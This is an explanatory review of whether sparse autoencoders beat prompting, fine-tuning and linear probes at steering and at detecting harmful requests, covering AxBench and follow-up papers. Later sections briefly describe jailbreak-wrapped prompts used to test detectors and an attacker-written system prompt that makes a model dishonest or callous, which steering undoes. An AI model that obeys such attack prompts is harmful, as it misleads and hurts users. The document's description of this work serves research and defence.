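# When simple baselines beat interpretability methods on practical tasks

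## What counts as an interpretability method, and what counts as a baseline?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether its methods outperform simpler techniques on practical tasks. In the best-known comparisons, prompting, fine-tuning or a linear classifier beat methods built on sparse autoencoders, a tool in which the field had invested heavily.

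A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well, so nobody writes the rules it follows, and the weights come without an explanation. Interpretability researchers therefore study the intermediate results a model computes between its input and its output. One motive is safety, since a model might behave well in tests for reasons its answers do not reveal.

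Testing whether it is useful in practice to look inside a model requires a downstream task, which is a job that one can state and score without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests. A baseline is the simpler or standard method that a new method has to beat on that task. The usual baselines are prompting (telling the model in words what to do) and fine-tuning (training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour). Neither requires knowing what the model computes internally.

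### Activations, probes and directions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are the model's activations, and h denotes one of them. Many methods assume that a concept such as baseball corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further h extends in that direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as somewhat contested.

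A linear probe is a simple way to look for such a direction. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records h for each, and fits a classifier:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each weight times its number. The term b is a constant offset, the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b and does not change the language model.

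Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for image networks and likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe after the first block of layers misclassified 94% of the validation images, and a probe after the last block misclassified 31%. Alain and Bengio used the probes to study how the network makes its classes separable from layer to layer, not to label the images, which already had labels.

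Difference-in-means finds a direction with no fitting at all:

w = (average h over positive examples) − (average h over negative examples)

The product w·h then scores new text, much as a probe does. The same vector can also steer the model, which means shifting its output towards the concept. To do this, one replaces h with h + αw, where α sets the strength, and the model continues from the altered activation.

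A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. Suppose the first number in h is the concept's strength plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The ideal detector is w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. But adding (1, −1) to h also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept. Difference-in-means gives (1, 0), the direction we want for steering, because the noise averages out. A similar effect may explain a result in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering towards them. Linear probes scored 0.940 at detection, measured by AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but only 0.098 out of 2 at steering.

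### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference-in-means both require someone to name the concept beforehand and supply labelled examples. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is attractive because it requires neither. It is a small, separate network that researchers train on many of a model's activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary.

The dictionary has many more entries than h has numbers. This design is based on the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. If so, a single number in h contributes to many unrelated concepts and means little by itself. Researchers hope the dictionary can separate these concepts.

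An autoencoder has two halves and a training loss:

- encoder: z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)
- decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
- loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The encoder computes one number for each latent, and f sets most of them to zero. In the JumpReLU version, which Google DeepMind used for its public Gemma Scope autoencoders, f keeps a value only if it reaches a threshold learned for that latent. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its latent's direction and adds up the results. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the number of active latents, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Other versions penalise the total size of the entries in z, or fix how many may be active.

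Take an activation of only three numbers, h = (3.1, 5.2, 1.5), and leave the offsets aside. Say the dictionary contains a "baseball" latent with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a "question" latent with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the encoder gives the first a value of 5, the second a value of 2 and everything else zero, the decoder returns

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 5.2, 1.6)

The reconstruction misses h by (0.1, 0, −0.1), a squared error of 0.02. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12. Adding a third latent that removed the error would raise the loss to 0.15, so training favours keeping two latents and leaving the error. If the error contains information that a later task needs, a classifier that uses only the latents cannot recover it.

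Training doesn't name the latents, so somebody has to add labels such as "baseball" and "question". Usually, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and proposes a short description. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat such a description as a hypothesis. A handful of selected passages is weak evidence for it, and tests on unseen text that includes near misses, such as cricket for the label "baseball", are much stronger evidence.

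Jørgensen and Hansen label latents using data that people have already tagged. They run posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange through the model, measure the share of each post's tokens on which each latent is active, and look for the latent that best predicts a given tag. The labelling procedure matters because a method can fail on a task simply because a label is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the autoencoders' poor results in their tests.

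Researchers can use a labeled latent to detect a concept or to steer the model. If the encoder gives the latent a value above zero in z, the concept is presumably present. To steer, they raise that value, multiply the increase by the latent's decoder direction, and add the result to the activation h. In the example, raising "baseball" from 5 to 10 turns h into (3.1, 5.2, 1.5) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (6.1, 9.2, 1.5). This edit keeps the small part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the effect of the edit isn't mixed up with the effect of a poor reconstruction.

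Detecting a concept with a single latent can fail because of absorption, where a specialised latent activates in place of a broader one on some text. For example, text about a particular baseball team may activate that team's latent and leave the "baseball" latent at zero, so an inactive latent is poor evidence that the concept is absent. An SAE probe, which is a classifier trained on z instead of h, reduces this problem by combining several latents. A k-sparse probe can use at most k of them.

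Jørgensen and Hansen regard a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. The formulas support this view, since a latent and a probe both multiply the activation vector h by weights, add an offset and apply a cut-off. They differ in training: a probe learns its weights from labelled examples of one concept, while a latent's weights are learned by training the autoencoder to reconstruct all activations using only a few latents at a time.

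### Why usefulness became the test

The training loss measures how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations and how few latents it needs, but not whether those latents are the units in which the model actually computes. Checking that would require a list of the model's true features, which nobody has. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no settled definition of a feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on autoencoders at Google DeepMind, are unsure whether a set of true concepts exists.

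*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data, which the researchers generated from features they chose, so the true features were known in advance. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data fairly well while missing most of the features that generated it.

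It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, because results on artificial data vary widely with the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 known features in which one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents per input and 23.4% with 50. But Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations, comparing trained autoencoders with versions whose latents had either their directions or their activation patterns fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on latent interpretability, and the trained ones scored 0.90. Scores for sparse probing and for editing the model were just as close, which makes it hard to treat such scores as proof that an autoencoder has found something.

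The Google DeepMind team ran into the same difficulty. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in autoencoders. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how much a lower but still imperfect error mattered, and it believes it learned far more once it turned to concrete tasks. Smith and colleagues reason that if autoencoders will one day help with hard problems such as detecting a deceptive model, they should make something possible today that was not easy before. The team tried using them to spot harmful requests, but linear probes did better.

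Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, makes a more general case for such tests in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. He worries that insights into a network may be illusory. His example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image on which a classifier supposedly relied. These maps looked convincing until other researchers applied the technique to a network with random weights and got equally convincing maps. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it to solve a problem. Marks also worries about insights that are true but trivial, and success on a task gives some protection against those too.

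He therefore asks for a "fair fight". Someone who uses data about honesty to develop an interpretability method for making a model more honest should compare it with instructing the model to be honest, showing it a few examples from the data in the prompt, and fine-tuning it on the data. The comparison can use a toy task, but it should include the best baseline that exists, which may not be the best one the researcher knows. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise call for strong baselines in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Barez, Haklay and colleagues want the field to judge its insights by the decisions and interventions they make possible.

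Usefulness is still only a proxy for understanding. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing a direction inside it. One part of the direction correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit worked through a mechanism the model does not otherwise use, so it controlled the model but gave a false explanation of it. Conversely, a correct explanation may give no advantage on a task that a prompt already handles well.

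### Where the line runs

Researchers generally count prompting as a baseline and a labelled latent as interpretability. They disagree about how to classify the linear probe, the method that beat autoencoders at detection.

In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. A probe that someone trains and then uses only for its classifications doesn't meet this definition, because nobody examines the direction w or learns anything from it. It is ordinary machine learning that takes activations as input instead of words. Whether a probe counts as interpretability therefore depends on how people use it, not on its mathematics. In a comment exchange about the Google DeepMind results, Marks allows that a probe is arguably an interpretability technique when researchers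 use it to discover a spurious correlation, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier should rely on.

Wu and colleagues divide the methods differently in AxBench, treating prompting and fine-tuning as baselines and grouping probes, difference-in-means and autoencoders as interpretability methods because they all work on the model's internal representations. The history of probes supports this grouping, since Alain and Bengio built them to understand a network's intermediate layers. Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that confining interpretability to analysis defines the field too narrowly. The benchmark's boundary is not entirely clean, though, because LoReFT, one of its fine-tuning baselines, also works by altering representations.

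*Prospects for Alignment Automation* offers a third definition, under which interpretability is any method with access to the model's internals that improves on purely behavioural baselines. Oddly, this means an interpretability method could never lose to such a baseline, because a method that lost would not qualify. Google DeepMind's team considers the naming question unimportant and speaks of "working with model internals".

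The first two definitions sort the common cases as follows.

| Method and use | If human understanding decides (Marks) | If work on internals decides (roughly AxBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting or ordinary fine-tuning | baseline | baseline |
| Linear probe, used only for its verdicts | baseline | interpretability |
| Linear probe, examined to see which cue it picked up | arguably interpretability | interpretability |
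| Latent that someone chooses by its label in order to steer | interpretability | interpretability |
| SAE probe whose latents an algorithm picks and nobody reads | baseline, on a strict reading | interpretability |

The last row is a difficult case for Marks's definition, which would exclude some of the best-known autoencoder experiments from interpretability. Marks thinks the test is fairer when a person reads the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use.

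From here on, linear probes that only classify and difference-in-means directions that nobody examines count as baselines. Methods built on sparse autoencoders count as interpretability methods, even where an algorithm picks the latents, because researchers built them to make models understandable and tested them as interpretability methods. This applies the label a little too readily to autoencoders and too sparingly to probes, but it separates the two groups of methods that the experiments compare.

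The steering results would mean the same thing under AxBench's grouping as under Marks's definition, because both treat prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, but the detection results would not. Under AxBench's grouping, a probe that beat an autoencoder would be one interpretability method outperforming another, with the better one being older and needing less compute. That would count against autoencoders but not against the field. Under Marks's definition, the same result suggests that the task did not need interpretability in the first place. Similarly, an AI research agent that discarded autoencoders and kept probes would still be doing interpretability under AxBench's grouping, but not under Marks's definition.

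## Do prompts and fine-tuning steer a model better than sparse autoencoders?

On Wu and colleagues' AxBench benchmark, prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 at steering, while sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Two later papers chose the latents more carefully and got much higher scores from autoencoders, but these were still below prompting. Both papers also changed the test conditions, so readers need to know how the benchmark works to judge how much of the improvement is real.

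### From a label to a steered response

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with short descriptions of each latent in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of these descriptions. One reads "terms related to programming errors and error handling". The team sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers: 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B, and 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B, which are open models from Google with about 2 and 9 billion weights. This choice of concepts should favour the autoencoders, since each concept already has a latent that supposedly represents it.

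Most of the rival methods need training examples. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and including the concept in each answer. The 72 negative examples, which all concepts share, are the Gemma model's answers to other instructions with no extra request. With 144 examples, each concept costs about $0.008.

The methods use this material in different ways:

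- Prompting ignores the examples. A language model writes a prompt telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers, and the prompt goes in front of the instruction.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W.
- LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) leaves all the weights alone and trains a small edit to the activations, which can change them only along a few directions.
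- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, reduces the edit to a single direction w for each concept. Training pursues two goals at once: w·h should be high on text that contains the concept, and adding w to the activations should make the positive examples more probable.
- Difference-in-means, linear probes and autoencoders all steer by adding their direction to the activation, as ReFT-r1 does after training.

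For the test, the team drew ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of requests to chatbots, and let the model write up to 128 tokens in reply. Methods that add a vector need a strength α, so the team tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning have no such setting, so the team did no comparable tuning for them.

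### What the score punishes

GPT-4o-mini then graded each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept (c), whether it relates to the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any grade is 0

In one reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen include graded responses that show the effect. They steered Gemma-2-9B with an "alcohol" latent and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. When steered with a "China" latent and asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, the same model gave a guide to Beijing. It received 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction,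 so the score was 0. Even with a 2 for fluency, the score would have been 0, whereas an ordinary average of the three grades would have been 1.33.

The formula therefore gives a low score to a method that does two things well and fails at the third, which makes it a severe test for methods that edit activations. Wu and colleagues found that raising the strength of the edit always lowered the instruction grade, whichever method they used. The edit has to be strong enough to bring in the concept but weak enough that the model still answers the question, and some directions may have no strength that does both.

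We can also use the formula to estimate how often each method failed outright. A response with no zero on any of the three questions scores at least 1, for three grades of 1, and at most 2. The autoencoders' average of 0.165 therefore means that only 8–17% of their responses had no zeros. For prompting, the share is between 45% and 89%.

### The scores

The table gives the main results. Each pair of numbers covers the two layers where Wu and colleagues tested the model, and the detection score is the average AUROC over all four sites.

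| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698, 0.731 | 1.075, 1.072 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701, 0.722 | 0.777, 0.764 | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.637, 0.641 | 0.602, 0.580 | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633, 0.509 | 0.630, 0.401 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297, 0.178 | 0.322, 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
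| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.177, 0.151 | 0.191, 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen on labelled data | 0.166, 0.132 | 0.186, 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.095, 0.091 | 0.108, 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT perform about equally well. On the larger model, prompting improves by about half, LoReFT improves slightly, and LoRA does not improve. A more capable model follows prompts better, but its added capability does not automatically make edits to its activations more effective.

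Averages can obscure a few concepts on which a method does very well or very badly, so Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the autoencoder concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. In their table, the win rates are 94.5% for prompting, 82.5% for LoRA, 81.8% for ReFT-r1 and 58.7% for difference-in-means. The paper's text instead gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference-in-means. Difference-in-means has a modest lead over the autoencoder, and prompting and fine-tuning have a much larger one.

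The linear probe easily beats the autoencoder at detection but steers worse, possibly because part of its direction only cancels noise. The two autoencoder rows also show that good detection does not guarantee good steering. Because the other methods had labelled examples and the autoencoder did not, Wu and colleagues also used the examples to find the latent that best separates positive from negative text. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A shortage of labelled data therefore does not explain the autoencoder's poor steering, at least when the data is used to find good detectors.

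The jump in detection is also less impressive than it looks. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to activations, reached 0.914, and an autoencoder latent chosen on labelled data is barely better. Text that a language model writes on request tends to contain telltale words, and Wu and colleagues included the word counter to exploit them.

The autoencoders' low scores might reflect how the team used them. The team tried the procedure that Anthropic's researchers prefer, which sets a latent to a fixed value instead of adding to the activation, but the average fell to 0.088. A mismatch between models could also have hurt the 2B scores, because the 2B autoencoders came from the version without instruction training, while the benchmark steers the version with it. But the 9B autoencoder whose concept list the team used came from the instruction-tuned model, and the 9B scores are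 hardly better. The choice of latent therefore seems the most likely cause.

### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that most people pick latents using the wrong evidence. They look at the text that activates a latent, which shows what it responds to in the input, but the latent's effect on the output may be quite different.

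To measure this effect, Arad and colleagues first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next token. The result is a list of the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then feed the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up strongly and check whether those tokens become more likely. Take the best-placed token on the list, with probability p and rank r among the |V| tokens of the vocabulary. The output score is the change in

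(1 − r/|V|) × p

between the normal run and the run with the latent turned up. For a token near the top of the ranking the bracket is almost 1, so the score is roughly the gain in probability. Computing it takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor and needs no examples of the concept.

Two latents of Gemma-2-2B show the difference. One, at layer 8, activates on the word "primary" and promotes the same word when its direction is decoded directly, but its output score is close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it enough to affect a sentence beginning "She saw a", the model kept repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, at layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. Few latents score highly both for detecting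 their own tokens and for driving the output. Latents that detect tokens are common in the first half of the model, while those that drive the output are common in the last third.

This would explain why choosing the best detector did not help in AxBench. A simple remedy is to discard latents with low output scores. In Arad and colleagues' tests, the strictest filter raised the number of promoted tokens per generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while random filtering had no effect. That result is slightly circular, since the output score and the success measure use the same list of 20 tokens. The AxBench test is more independent because a judge checks the text for the concept named in the label.

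On Gemma-2-9B the scores were as follows. Arad and colleagues copied the last three rows from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

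Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes autoencoders competitive with supervised methods. But the second row, their own run without filtering, is already far above the first. Compared with that run, the filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, the unexplained rise from 0.140 to 0.387 between the first two rows is three times as large as the rise from filtering.

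Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They also averaged each grade over five responses before taking the harmonic mean, which makes the score more lenient. Suppose one response contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with grades of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with grades of 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0. Averaging the grades first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Since the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA come from the stricter procedure, the table cannot establish that filtered autoencoders match them.

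Another drawback of the filter is that it drops concepts from the average, because each concept in the benchmark comes with only one latent. The other methods' averages cover all the concepts. In the separate tests on randomly chosen latents, even the mild threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60%. Anyone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent fails the filter has to find another latent or use another method.

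The results still support a weaker claim, that the standard way of picking latents does not get the best performance available, since the same judge and scoring gave better results with the filter than without it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the latents most strongly associated statistically with a behaviour are not the best choice for steering it. A concept is often split over several latents, and the paper finds that latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, which suggests using these neighbours too.

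### Starting from better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the labels were the problem. They applied their labelling procedure, which uses Stack Exchange tags, to eleven forums on topics from cooking to law. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, then steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 with the 50 best matches. To avoid overfitting the method to its test, they set its parameters using only seven of the forums and only layer 32.

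With tags from several forums, the autoencoders came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, about 0.6, but prompting stayed clearly ahead. Unlike Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen also reproduced the poor AxBench result under their own conditions, where 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low. A more lenient judge therefore does not explain the improvement. Their way of editing activations does not explain it either, because they set latents to fixed values, which did worse for Wu and colleagues.

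Still, the comparison is weak evidence of parity with LoRA because the two methods were tested on different concepts. The LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts, many of which are long, technical descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen used tags such as "China" or "dinosaur". Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, possibly because the model handles simpler labels better. LoRA might well have scored higher on the tags too, but nobody trained it on them.

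The list also favoured the autoencoder. A user normally has a concept in mind and then looks for a way to steer towards it, but Jørgensen and Hansen searched over many latents and many tags for the pairs that fit best. Their average therefore covers concepts that the autoencoder happens to represent well. It shows that some latents steer well and can be found using labelled text, but not how often an autoencoder will have a good latent for a concept that somebody else has picked.

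They also tuned the strength for each latent separately, trying 20 values on 20 instructions. They say AxBench instead applied one strength to all latents, but Wu and colleagues write in AxBench that they selected the strength independently for every concept. The newer paper therefore differs only in using more instructions to choose the strength and more data for each score. That makes the choice more reliable, but it can hardly explain a rise from below 0.2 to around 0.6.

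When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output-score filter, performance fell only modestly, which complicates the explanation that Arad and colleagues gave. Latents that matched human tags well were mostly good at steering anyway. They call this surprising, since a latent that correlates with a topic need not cause the model to write about it. The latents from their procedure also steered better than random ones even under the original Neuronpedia labels, so the search finds better latents as well as better labels.

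Steering with latents nearly matched prompting on the concept grade, so its lower overall score must come mainly from the grades for fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage", which makes it less suitable for products than for research. Strict grading may explain some of the remaining gap. When they steered towards Spain, the model wrote a program with a comment in Spanish, and when they steered towards cavalry, it wrote a sentence about a horse. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, gave both answers 0 for the concept. Such strictness probably hurts prompting less, because a prompt names the concept outright.

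The result has not yet carried over to another model family. Jørgensen and Hansen tried Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, with its own public autoencoders, but could not steer it well.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers trained these models to follow instructions. A prompt to mention baseball draws on that training, while adding a vector to layer 20 puts the model in a state that its training didn't cover.

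For someone who needs a steered model, this does not matter. The instruction training has already happened, a prompt takes almost no effort to write, and there is no practical reason to build an alternative that cannot beat it. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the comparison matters for most applications. Their complaint has more force if the question is whether a latent's label is accurate. If a latent reliably makes the model write about dinosaurs, that is good evidence for the label "dinosaur", even if a prompt would have produced more mentions of dinosaurs and better prose.

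Autoencoders would have lost in AxBench even if prompting had been excluded, because LoReFT, LoRA and ReFT-r1 also beat them by wide margins after training on a small set of inexpensive examples. Wu and colleagues tried ReFT-r1 with as few as three positive and three negative examples and found that its performance levels off well before the full 144. The main attraction of autoencoders is that they need no labelled data. This advantage is therefore small when one can name the concept and have a language model write the examples, but larger when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

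Difference-in-means is an even closer comparison, because it edits activations the same way and gains no more from instruction training than a latent does. Its lead in AxBench was small, and the better-chosen latents of the later papers would probably overtake it. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a larger gap on CLaS-Bench, which tests making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. On a combined measure of language and relevance, difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to the raw activations and 42.3 when applied to autoencoder latents. The two versions worked at different layers, 20 and 25, because the selection and the available layers differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the autoencoder.

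A better argument that the comparison is unfair is that AxBench asks the model to mention a named and often very specific thing, which is easy to request in words. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompting with activation steering for personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Activation steering could match or even beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the two finer levels, while prompting was equally strong at all three. AxBench's concepts are closer to the finer levels, so its results probably overstate prompting's advantage for broad changes in tone or attitude.

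Activation edits can outperform prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit to imitate the changes that a steering prompt causes inside the model. On the layer-20 concepts of AxBench, the edit outscored both prompting and LoRA for both sizes of Gemma-2. The gain came from answers that expressed the concept more strongly, though on the 2B model they also became noticeably less relevant to the question. The method learns from prompts rather than from an autoencoder's dictionary. Its success makes it harder to blame the autoencoders' low scores on activation steering itself, since the activations evidently contain directions that work much better.

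### Larger models and hostile prompts

AxBench, Arad and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen all tested models with at most 9 billion weights. AxBench left out Gemma-2-27B because the list of labels for its autoencoders is not public. Models in commercial use are generally far more capable than the ones tested, and prompting improved sharply between the 2B and 9B models, so its lead would probably grow further.

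AxBench may understate that lead. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by several of AxBench's creators, extends the tests to Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion weights. It argues that the 128-token limit restricts what one can learn, especially about larger models. Steering scores rose with the permitted length for almost all models, so the follow-up uses the length at which prompting did best. It also introduces RePS, a better way of training a steering vector. In the comparison across levels of detail, RePS consistently beat difference-in-means but still trailed prompting overall.

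Prompting also won when the target was a way of writing instead of a topic. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tried to make seven instruction-tuned models explain things through analogies. Explicitly asking for an analogy worked best on all seven. Adding an analogy direction also helped, but the gain varied widely by model. The harmonic mean of the grades rose by 0.53–0.80 points on Gemma-2 and by only 0.15 on Llama-3.1. On Gemma-2, the benefit also collapsed when the direction was added at more than its best strength, which is not a risk with prompting.

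All these tests assume that whoever writes the prompt wants the model to behave well. Wu and colleagues cite jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training, as one reason to seek an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) examines a case in which an attacker controls the system prompt and uses it to tell the model to be dishonest or callous. On Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, such a prompt lowered the honesty score from 94 to 31 and the compassion score from 83 to 20. All three steering methods in the study restored both traits, on this model and on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, and two of them kept the text coherent at every steering strength. The best layers to steer were about halfway through Qwen and 29–40% of the way through Llama, so a developer would have to search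 for them in each new model, which prompting doesn't require.

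## Do sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts?

A company that runs a chatbot wants to notice when a user asks for help with something harmful, even if the request is unlike anything in the detector's training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on this task because they thought autoencoders might do better than simpler methods. A plain linear probe was nearly perfect on unfamiliar prompts, and no probe built on autoencoder latents matched it. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 other datasets and also found no overall benefit from autoencoders. Latents were more helpful for finding faults in the training data, though simpler tools can find some of the same faults.

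### Why a few latents might transfer better

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn from its training examples: noise, spurious correlations and the true signal. Noise is specific to individual examples, so learning it doesn't help on new examples, even from the same source. Spurious correlations hold only within that source, while the true signal also holds outside it. Given enough data, a probe learns to ignore noise, and its performance on unfamiliar prompts then depends on how much it relies on spurious correlations.

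If the harmful requests in a training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a dense probe, which has thousands of weights, can use length along with many other weak cues. A sparse SAE probe can use only a few latents. If the dictionary has latents for danger and violence, these should predict the labels better than length does, so the probe should use them instead. Smith and colleagues therefore expected sparse SAE probes to do better than dense probes on unfamiliar prompts, though not on familiar ones.

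This restriction is the only possible advantage of a latent-based probe, since latents contain no information that h lacks. The argument also depends on harmful intent being a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, each with its own latent or small group of latents.

### The test at Google DeepMind

The team trained on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts came from three sources: AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests; a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake because they sound toxic; and an internal chat dataset. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the OOD test.

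The team also disguised many of the prompts. It added jailbreaks to harmful requests. The training prompts used role-play and a machine-generated suffix, and the OOD test used two other published jailbreaks. The team also embedded harmful-sounding text in harmless tasks. In the training prompts, the model had to count the words in the text or ignore it as one item in a list. In the OOD test, the model had to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. A request kept the label "harmful" even if a jailbreak worked and the model no longer refused, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting refusals.

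All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set, where it ranked the harmful prompt above the harmless one in about 999 of 1,000 random pairs.

Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training set properly, although the best of them came close to the linear probe in some out-of-distribution tests. Smith and colleagues report in their results that using five or more latents nearly closed the gap, but they say in their summary that it took about 20 to fit the training set. These k-sparse probes did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, whereas the hypothesis was that sparse probes would gain on the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts.

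Another experiment tested whether the autoencoder discards information the task needs. The team trained a dense probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h. With the public Gemma Scope autoencoder, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the OOD set. The probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain the loss. The part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct apparently matters much more for unfamiliar prompts than for familiar ones.

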